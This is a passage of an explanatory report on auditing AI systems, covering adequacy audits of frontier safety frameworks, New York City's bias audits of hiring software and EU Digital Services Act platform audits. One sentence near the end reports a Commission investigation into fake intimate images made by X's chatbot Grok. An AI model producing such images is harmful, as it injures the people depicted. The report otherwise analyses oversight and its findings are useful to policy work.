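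The EU's AI Office receives the full framework within five business days of the company confirming it. The company does not have to wait for approval, but the office can still look into the framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, including by demanding information or recalling a model. Whether anyone outside the company judges a framework's adequacy therefore depends largely on what the AI Office chooses to do with it.

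### Twelve frameworks compared

Outsiders can also judge published frameworks without being asked. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). Each framework got between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the three risk areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores.

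Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying each other's practices. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and hardly any had a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

This study examined the requirements that companies had set themselves, so it could find problems that checking only whether companies met them would miss. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on what its models could do before extra precautions applied. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack capabilities. The final framework, released in August, left out the limits, so an audit of whether xAI conformed to it would have had no limit to check.

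However, Stelling and colleagues say they assessed whether commitments were present, not whether they were good. A company could score well for having a danger threshold even if the threshold was far too high. In a sense, they carried out another conformity check, this time of the frameworks against an outside benchmark. They describe the benchmark as aspirational and assume that a better framework means less risk, which nobody has yet shown. They also scored only what companies had written down, so the score would be too low for a company with good unwritten practices and too high for one that ignored its own promises.

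The scores also depend on who assigns them and what they cover. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that looked at more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scores are also becoming outdated. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had assessed. But some of the gaps seem to have persisted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that updated frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who makes the decisions.

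### What an adequacy audit needs

The eye-disease example suggests five conditions for an adequacy audit that outsiders can rely on.

Someone other than the organization being audited has to set the criteria. The model passed because the vendor's photographs were easier than the clinics', and a company that chooses its own test will usually choose one it can pass. Audits of large online platforms in Europe have a similar problem, because the platforms define many of the criteria. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to define criteria themselves instead of validating an approach the company picked.

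The requirement also needs a stated purpose. An auditor can test whether a rule gets people treated before they lose their sight, but not whether it keeps risk "acceptable" until somebody defines acceptable risk. This is a serious obstacle for frontier AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk as a current limitation of safety frameworks.

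Next, the auditor needs evidence of outcomes. Somebody had to examine all 5,000 clinic patients, including those the model had cleared, because examining only the patients it flagged wouldn't reveal the ones it missed. Such evidence is much scarcer for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, so auditors would have to rely on near misses, tests and experience from other industries, and should be less confident in their conclusions.

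The auditor must also be allowed to criticise the rule. If her contract covers only whether the model met the limit, she may not be able to include the clinic results in her report, even if she has seen them. The contract would have to let her include them and publish her conclusions.

Finally, someone with the power to change the rule must be required to reconsider it. Here that is the regulator, which might have six months to change the rule or explain publicly why it is keeping it. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter suggested something similar: that the Commission review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with input from independent experts.

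Neither of the adequacy checks on safety frameworks meets all five conditions. Companies that sign the EU Code must update a framework they find inadequate, but they are judging their own rules. Stelling and colleagues were free to criticise any company, but they had no evidence of outcomes, and no company had to reply.

### The case against

One objection is that adequacy is too subjective to audit, because auditors who agree on the 72 missed cases may still disagree about whether the rule is adequate. Companies could then shop around for a lenient auditor. Lam and colleagues say that little prevents this in AI auditing even when auditors only check compliance, and judging adequacy would give a lenient auditor more discretion.

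This is a good reason for auditors to publish their evidence and reasoning, as Stelling and colleagues did, so that readers can disagree with them on particular points. It is a weaker reason to avoid the question, because conformity audits involve judgement too. An auditor of hiring software, for example, has to consider whether to compare men's and women's interview rates or their hiring rates. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from poor auditors. Its standards would need government approval.

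Liability is a more practical worry. An auditor who declares a rule adequate could be sued when somebody goes blind, and Lam and colleagues note that auditors already risk liability for false assurance because the field has no standard practices. Fear of being sued might drive good auditors away or lead them to fill their reports with disclaimers. Brundage and colleagues suggest legally protecting good-faith auditors if they follow established best practice. Protection without that condition would remove one of the main reasons to be careful. Auditors could also limit their exposure by reporting what they found ("the model missed 18% of cases in these clinics between March and June") without guaranteeing that any rule is safe.

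The objection that auditors would be making policy is harder to answer. Nobody elected them, and they may have interests of their own. Lam and colleagues, for example, disclose that they all work for a company that sells AI audits and would benefit if more organisations had to buy them. They also warn that companies may capture the process of writing audit standards.

The best reply is to let auditors say that a rule is failing but have somebody else choose the new one. Suppose the vendor could make the model more sensitive, so that it missed 36 of the 400 people in the clinics instead of 72, but also sent another 460 healthy people to a specialist. That is about 13 unnecessary appointments for each extra person found. An auditor can check those numbers, but the regulator should decide whether the change is worthwhile, because that depends on how many specialists there are and which other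 patients would have to wait.

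## What did New York City's hiring-software audits change?

New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, requires a bias audit but sets no limit for the software to meet, whereas the regulator in the eye-disease example set a limit on missed cases. The city passed the law in 2021, and when it took effect in July 2023, no other government had required bias audits of commercial AI systems. Several research teams and a state auditor have since studied it.

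### What the law requires

The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people applying for a job or promotion, if the employer relies on it heavily enough. An employer that uses such a tool has three duties:

- hire an independent auditor to check it for bias every year;
- publish a summary of the results on its website;
- tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law leaves out age, disability and pregnancy.

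An employer can publish terrible audit results and keep using the tool without fixing it, although other laws forbid discrimination. A candidate who dislikes the results can ask for a different process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law's duties apply to employers, although most of them lease their tools from software companies. Many of those companies are based outside the city's jurisdiction.

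### Impact ratios and unknown applicants

The auditor starts with the selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants that the tool moves forward. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 men and 450 women advance, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.45. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the women's ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.

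The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, from 1978 US federal guidelines. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If only 380 women had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.76, below the benchmark. The benchmark is a rough guide, not a legal definition of discrimination. An employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a hiring process with a higher one may still be illegal.

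The ratio of 0.90 also covers only applicants who stated their sex. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how far the others could change such a ratio. They assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, and kept the other groups' selection rates fixed. If *s* women advanced out of *n*, and *x* applicants did not state their sex, then:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ women's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

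The lower limit applies if none of the unknown applicants advanced, and the upper limit if all of them did. With 200 unknown applicants, the women's rate could be as low as 450 / 1,200 = 0.375. Dividing that by the men's rate of 0.50 gives an impact ratio of 0.75, so a tool that seemed to pass may have failed.

| Applicants of unknown sex | Women's rate divided by men's | If all were women, the ratio falls below 0.8 when |
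|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | never |
| 200 | 0.75 to 1.08 | fewer than 30 of them advanced (15%) |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 1.45 | fewer than 350 of them advanced (35%) |

With 200 unknown applicants, a failure would require an unusually large gap between the share of women among them who advanced and the 45% of other women who did. With 1,000, a fairly small gap would be enough. Some New York employers lacked this information for far more applicants than they had it for.

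### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some organisations had overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

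Researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Comparing the two figures somewhat exaggerates the gap, because some of that software doesn't score applicants and some of the companies may not hire in New York, but these reasons are unlikely to explain all of it.

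In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. But Gerchick and colleagues argue that the published ratios are a poor guide to how the tools treat real applicants.

One problem is that the law lets auditors use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and about 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would make the results meaningless as evidence about the tool. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

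Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. This gives them larger samples, but an employer can then publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found some identical results in the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue's tools. Pooling may explain this, but readers can't tell whether it does.

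Pooling matters because employers use the same tool differently. When a tool produces scores, the auditor has to report how many people in each group scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 30 / 70, or 0.43.

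The most common problem, found in 83% of the audits, was that the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Using the method above, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could actually have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest. These percentages show how many of the published ratios readers can't rely on, not how many tools failed.

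### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The data don't show that the roughly 95% of employers for which the students found no audit were breaking the law.

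An employer with no published audit may not use such software, or may use it in a way that the law doesn't cover. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same CV-scoring software. One gives the score 60% of the weight in its decisions, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 40% and the interview 45%, and never lets the score override anything else, so it doesn't need one. Outsiders can't tell which of the two employers needs the audit.

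Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an investigator can't count a missing audit as a violation without knowing whether the law applied. They contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Employers can also email the notice after someone applies, and the students would have missed those emails because they didn't apply. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell students, so it may not represent the whole city.

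But some employers were probably breaking the law. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. If employers with bad results were more likely to do this, the published audits would make hiring software look fairer than it is. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% that Gerchick and colleagues found later, because each audit contains many ratios and their figure counts any audit with at least one below 0.8. But it is hard to reconcile with what auditors said, which was that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule.

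### The auditors' own account

Those remarks come from *Auditing Work* (2024), for which Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners in the second half of 2023. The interviewees mostly liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. Some who knew how the city had drafted the law blamed its narrow definition of covered tools on lobbying by software companies and large employers.

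Auditors often had trouble getting data. The employer pays for the audit, but the software company often holds the information and has no legal duty to share it. Non-disclosure agreements sometimes blocked access too. When auditors got data, the city's guidance gave little direction on which parts to use. One auditor said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the US population is roughly half female.

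Auditors also disagreed about what independence meant. Some thought they should only assess the tool, while others also advised the client on how to improve it. In a few early cases, another department of the employer did the audit, on the grounds that this was independent enough. These accounts come from a small group, and some auditors who had published reports declined to take part. Still, auditors have little reason to exaggerate how easily a colleague could rig an audit, since that would make their own audits look less valuable.

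### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcing agency

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The agency had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these included doubts about auditors' independence, data and methods, and about where companies had posted the results. The agency had access to technical experts in another city department but made little use of them. It had also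 taken its list of companies from the Cornell and ACLU researchers' published work, so its review left out employers that had published nothing.

The agency relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received only two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's information and complaint line. Of 12 test calls, nine never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. With so small a sample, the true share of lost calls might be closer to half, but that would still be a serious fault in a system that depends on complaints. Few rejected applicants would have called anyway, because they seldom know that software scored them.

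The agency replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. The second claim is weak, because an agency that receives two complaints and reviews only employers with published audits would see little evidence even if violations were common.

The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify how to complain, train staff and review audits more carefully. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It thus rejected several of the recommendations most likely to lead to a penalty. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of what the agency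 refused is specific and does not make the Comptroller look influential.

There are signs of a tougher approach in 2026. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, now runs the agency. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, notes that the agency has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their hiring tools. However, no fine under Local Law 144 appears to have been publicly reported since the Comptroller's audit, although the agency may be investigating employers privately.

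### Does publication deter bad tools?

Defenders of the law can reply that fines were never meant to be its main way of changing behavior. Employers who have to publish a tool's audit results may drop a bad tool to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit, and software companies may then improve their products to keep customers. If so, a count of audits and fines would miss the law's main effects.

There is some evidence that the law changed how employers use AI in hiring. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. A lawyer interviewed for Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) said that some employers had given up AI in hiring altogether. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had led some clients to think harder about how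 they used AI, though several of those auditors also sold advice on that subject. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to bring about change by prompting this kind of reflection.

But this is evidence that the law deterred employers from using hiring software, not that it deterred biased software in particular. An employer might drop a fair tool because the audit is a nuisance. The lawyer's clients worried that without the software they would reach fewer candidates from diverse backgrounds, since some industries had traditionally hired through alumni networks and word of mouth. The law doesn't require employers to publish selection rates for human recruiters, so nobody can tell from the audits whether abandoning a tool made hiring fairer.

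Having to publish poor results can also lead an employer to withhold the audit rather than drop the tool. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. If it publishes nothing, it risks a fine of at most $1,500 a day for a single violation, or $547,500 a year, and until now it has had little reason to expect a fine at all. A lawyer might well advise it to keep using the tool and not publish the audit. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have stopped using the tool or only stopped publishing the results.

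The audits alone are not enough to settle the question. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some follow-ups seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier reports, and many did not identify the tool's version, so a better ratio might reflect different applicants rather than better software. A more informative study would compare the same employers' selection rates in New York and in cities without such a law, before and after July 2023. This would require hiring records that employers currently have no duty to release.

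The law has had a clearer influence on other legislation. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut has passed a hiring-software law that draws on New York's and is due to take effect in October 2027. Connecticut's law requires employers to tell candidates about the software. It does not require a bias audit, though courts may take anti-bias testing into account. Illinois has instead prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it.

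## What have audits of large online platforms in Europe changed?

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a large online platform that gets a poor audit must publish the audit and say publicly what it will do about the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't follow them. Employers in New York, by contrast, can publish a poor audit and do nothing about it. Companies have gone through three rounds of the European audits since 2024, and the duty to respond has so far produced mostly small changes.

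### The yearly cycle

The Act's strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means that about a tenth of the EU's population uses them every month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the list includes Chinese and European companies as well as American ones, from TikTok and X to Booking.com and Pornhub. Each company on it goes through three steps a year:

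1. It assesses the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content, harm to children and effects on elections, and takes measures to reduce them.
2. It hires and pays an independent auditor, who decides for each of its legal obligations whether the conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.
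3. It publishes an implementation report, which sets out how it has followed the auditor's recommendations or why it hasn't.

These are big jobs. Google had 352 obligations to account for across five services in its second year.

The obligations cover several kinds of AI system, including those that recommend posts and videos, moderate content and target adverts. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine. It was the first chatbot to be designated, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users. X's first audit report came a year after its duties began. On the same timetable,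 ChatGPT's would arrive in late 2027.

### Criteria supplied by the platform

The large accountancy firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, the legal scholar Holznagel read most of the reports to see how the auditors had interpreted the law. Much of the Act is vague. For example, it requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner and to suspend people who "frequently" post illegal content.

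In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of each obligation into the space for audit criteria and added Meta's definition of a vague term where Meta had one. It mostly didn't interpret the terms itself, and its contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. The audit firms worked under ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard that presumes criteria set by law are suitable, so they could use the legal text alone as their criteria.

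Holznagel objects that an auditor who adopts the company's definition is checking whether the company complies with its own reading of the law. Under the Commission's audit rules, companies must give auditors their benchmarks, but he argues that this can't relieve auditors of the duty to assess compliance with the Act itself. His example is the rule that users must be able to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that the choice on Facebook and Instagram was "non-sticky", meaning it didn't last. EY had not worked out what an effective choice would require, and it did not mention the problem.

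One useful by-product of the practice is that the public can now read some of the platforms' definitions. Facebook considers 72 hours "timely" for handling a complaint about its moderation decisions. It counts a user as posting illegal content "frequently" after seven violations in a year, and its first response is to block the account in the relevant country for 24 hours. Holznagel thinks this is surprisingly lenient. Regulators can dispute the seven-violation threshold more easily now that they can see it.

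### Systemic risk and algorithms

The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is the most ambitious part of the Act and the hardest to audit. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that auditors mostly checked procedures: whether the company had a documented process, and whether it had linked each risk to a measure to reduce it. Platforms must also assess a new feature before launch if it could seriously affect these risks. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, but they named no feature that should have been assessed.

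This kind of audit can miss a great deal. Suppose a video platform rates the risk of showing teenagers content about extreme dieting as two out of five. The auditor can confirm that the score has a written rationale and a manager approved it, without finding out how many such videos a 14-year-old actually sees. The Commission's audit rules require auditors to assess whether a platform's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but the more detailed instructions that follow are largely about how the company made its assessment. Albert also points out that these duties had no settled benchmarks in the first year, so some caution was understandable.

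What the auditors wrote about algorithms is harder to excuse. In its report on YouTube, EY stated that "we do not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on how the algorithmic systems were designed, operated and monitored. KPMG made a similar statement about TikTok, and Deloitte about LinkedIn. EY's reason was that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel replies that this is a reason to test them. EY did use some of YouTube's code to confirm that the main factors in the platform's recommendations matched the public description. That check is useful, but it doesn't show whether the recommendations are harmful.

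### Refusing to conclude

Auditors left out many of the provisions under which the European Commission was investigating their clients. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG left out six for TikTok. In both cases, these included the main duties on systemic risk.

EY argued that it lacked enough evidence to form an opinion because the Commission might hold significant evidence that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised auditors to withhold an opinion in many such cases. Albert suspects that the auditors were also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

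Holznagel rejects several possible defences for skipping provisions under investigation. The Act contains no exception for them. Confidential material might justify redacting the public version of a report, but not skipping the work. The auditors could not blame their clients either, since EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. A company's right not to incriminate itself is limited, and the auditors had not relied on it.

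Another problem with EY's argument is that it would apply to any audit, since somebody else, such as a whistleblower or a journalist, may always hold evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Auditors normally deal with this by gathering what evidence they can and stating its limits. If anything, an open investigation is a reason to look harder at the issues it covers.

### One rule, several tests

Even when auditors reached conclusions, they could use the same word for very different work. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how EY and KPMG tested compliance with three rules about algorithms in the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Two of the researchers read each report in full, and the team then recorded the method, evidence, stated limits and conclusion for each rule on each platform.

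| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform selects content for them | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not tell whether the options had worked all year |
| No adverts based on profiling for users known to be minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in sorting minors from adults, but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Did not examine age detection, because of a Commission investigation |
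| No adverts targeted using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that advertisers were responsible for their data by contract | Tested whether the system blocked adverts with banned keywords |

None of the three tests for the last rule would show whether an advertiser could reach people with a particular illness indirectly, by targeting their other interests. EY did more on the first rule for YouTube than for Facebook, so differences between audit firms don't fully explain the variation.

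Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted the limits of its tests, while other platforms got positive ones on no better evidence. If this is typical, an auditor that is open about such limits makes its client look worse. But four reports by two firms are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers saw only the public versions, which leave out confidential annexes on method.

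One proposal is to test platforms from outside with simulated users. In its example, automated accounts posing as people aged 14–17 and 18–25 would have the same interests and watch videos for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the younger accounts did not see significantly fewer adverts matching their interests, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

This would be better than accepting a stated age, but the decision rule needs work. With few accounts, the test might miss a real difference between minors and adults, and the auditor would wrongly accuse the platform. A platform that profiled minors half as much as adults would pass, even though the law forbids any profiling of minors for adverts. Comparing minors with each other would be better. If 15-year-olds who watch gaming videos see many more gaming adverts than 15-year-olds who watch beauty videos, the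 platform is probably using their behaviour to choose adverts, though it might only be matching adverts to the video on screen.

### X and its two auditors

The Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023, and FTI Consulting began X's first audit in March 2024. FTI was not part of the accountants' consensus, and it assessed the provisions under investigation. In August 2024 it gave a negative opinion, which X published as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*.

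FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not clearly included its recommender systems in its assessment of each risk. X said it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately, but FTI never saw the document. X judged whether its safeguards worked only by how much bad content users still reported. It also counted its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which some borderline posts stay up but reach fewer people, only as a safeguard. FTI wanted X to examine the policy's risks as well.

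A month later, in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X accepted some of the smaller recommendations. It fixed a faulty link to its contact forms, published the page in more languages, and promised accuracy figures for its moderation in each EU language. But it refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on assessing and reducing systemic risk and on its public archive of adverts. Each time, X said it would wait because the Commission was investigating, the law was uncertain, and the Commission's decision might conflict with the auditor's findings.

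X had other reasons for rejecting stronger age checks. It argued that minors were a very small share of its users, that the Commission had not yet issued guidelines, and that the technical standard FTI suggested could involve collecting extra personal data, which the Act says platforms need not do. These are legitimate reasons to give an auditor, even if they are wrong. X's argument about the investigation is weaker, because X would need to know whether its safeguards worked whatever the Commission decided, though it might reasonably have hesitated to rebuild its recommender system twice.

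For its second audit, X hired the accountancy firm BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers 75 requirements. BDO reached positive conclusions, with or without comments, on 51 of them. For another 14, it could check only the design of X's processes, because nothing that year had required X to use them. It reached no conclusion on the remaining ten, including both of the systemic risk provisions that FTI had marked as negative, because the Commission was investigating them.

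BDO's overall opinion was also "negative", but only because of the ten missing conclusions. BDO wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". The criticism had disappeared between the two audits, but comparing only the headline results would not show this.

There is no public proof that X changed auditors to achieve this. Companies have legitimate reasons to switch, and Albert notes that some EU audit regimes require it. He still finds the choice conspicuous because, of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Whatever the motive, X could reasonably expect BDO to follow its industry's guidance, and the Act allowed the switch.

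The second round of audits covered 23 services, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). KPMG (2026), which audits some of them, reported that across all the results, positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The platforms may have improved, but the figures also seem to exclude cases where auditors declined to reach a conclusion, since the positive, "positive with comments" and negative shares add up to 100%. If auditors reached 100 conclusions one year, 11 of them negative, and declined to conclude on five of those 11 the next year, the negative share would fall to 6 out of 95, or about 6%, even if no platform had changed anything.

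### What the Commission did with FTI's audit

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for deceiving users with its "verified" checkmarks, keeping an inadequate archive of adverts and obstructing researchers who wanted public data. X had argued that its archive had passed the audit. The Commission replied in *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that a positive conclusion does not bind it and that it need not accept an audit's outcome "at face-value".

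The Commission did use FTI's observations. FTI got an error message when it tried to get data from the archive through X's programming interface, which the Act requires. It also wrote that the archive was too difficult for an average user to search. FTI still rated X's compliance with the main rule on the archive "positive with comments", and it gave X a plain "positive" on researchers' access to data. The most critical auditor of the first round had therefore passed X on two points where the Commission found violations, and its notes from trying the archive were more useful than its conclusions.

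The audit was only a small part of the Commission's evidence. Its staff had tested X's advert archive and found that X made users wait 200 seconds for a report that it could deliver in 15. A French researcher had searched the archive for 250 randomly chosen adverts that X had shown to users, and found 58% of them.

The audit also did not start the case, since the Commission sent X its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024, about six weeks before FTI finished. X said that its programming interface had failed in the Commission's trials because of a bug, which it fixed on 13 July. Because the fix came the day after the preliminary findings, it is about as clearly attributable to them as any response in this field. It is less clear how well the fix worked. FTI reported in August that its own test had failed, but it may have run the test before the fix.

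### The 2026 reports

Companies began publishing the third round of reports in late November 2026, and some are still missing. Scott and Jahangir (2026) searched the available reports for *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* and found that child safety dominated them. Most companies now compare their practices with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. Snapchat, for example, added the risks of children under 13 using its service and of criminals recruiting minors.

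These changes to risk assessments may or may not lead to changes in the products, but they show that a clear benchmark can affect how platforms assess risk. The first-round auditors had little to measure child protection against, whereas auditors and platforms now have a common standard from the regulator.

A platform may not follow a standard even when it is clear. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

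Pornhub kept an auditor that had criticised it and got the same criticism again, which suggests that auditors don't always please whoever pays them. Dependence on the client's money probably affects which auditor a company chooses more than what a particular auditor will write. A company that wants a gentler audit can find one, as plants in Gujarat could before the regulator began assigning their auditors. But if a company doesn't mind a bad opinion, it can keep the same auditor without changing the policy that was criticised.

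Generative AI appears throughout the new risk assessments. Google added risks related to people turning to AI when they are thinking about suicide, and to unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere. The Commission is investigating X over such images made by its own chatbot, Grok. If X's auditor follows the previous year's practice, it may leave out the relevant provisions because they are under investigation.

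### Audits or investigations?

On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts. Its investigation showed that millions of these adverts had appeared billions of times in the EU. Many used AI-generated or manipulated content to suggest that public figures had made money from an investment. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but the risk "remained largely unchanged" over its first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover.

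Yearly audits should catch this kind of failure, in which a company records the same risk every year and does too little about it. Yet in the first round EY had declined to conclude on Meta's main duties to assess and reduce risk, because the Commission was investigating them. The Commission's press release lists its evidence as public information, internal responses, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints that reached it through the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, but doesn't mention the audits. The list may be incomplete, but there is no sign that the audits contributed much.

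In a similar case, KPMG declined to give a conclusion on AliExpress's handling of systemic risk in the first round of audits, and the Commission has since fined the company €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

The larger changes on record mostly came from the Commission's direct pressure. TikTok withdrew TikTok Lite Rewards, a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, from the EU after the Commission opened proceedings and before any platform had published an audit. The changes that can be traced to X's audit were smaller and affected contact pages, reporting and internal procedures. None of the reports discussed here documents a company redesigning a recommender system because of an auditor's finding.

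Audits may have had effects inside companies that cannot be measured from the public reports. For example, a compliance officer may get more attention from managers by pointing to next year's audit. FTI noted that X's compliance staff had often waited a long time for answers from the rest of the business.

The Commission's investigations are also slow. The Commission took two years to fine X, and had still not decided the part of the case about systemic risk. Its preliminary finding against Meta came more than two and a half years after the investigation opened. Independent auditors with access to a company's data and staff could have supplied useful evidence in the meantime, but most of them declined to reach conclusions in those periods.

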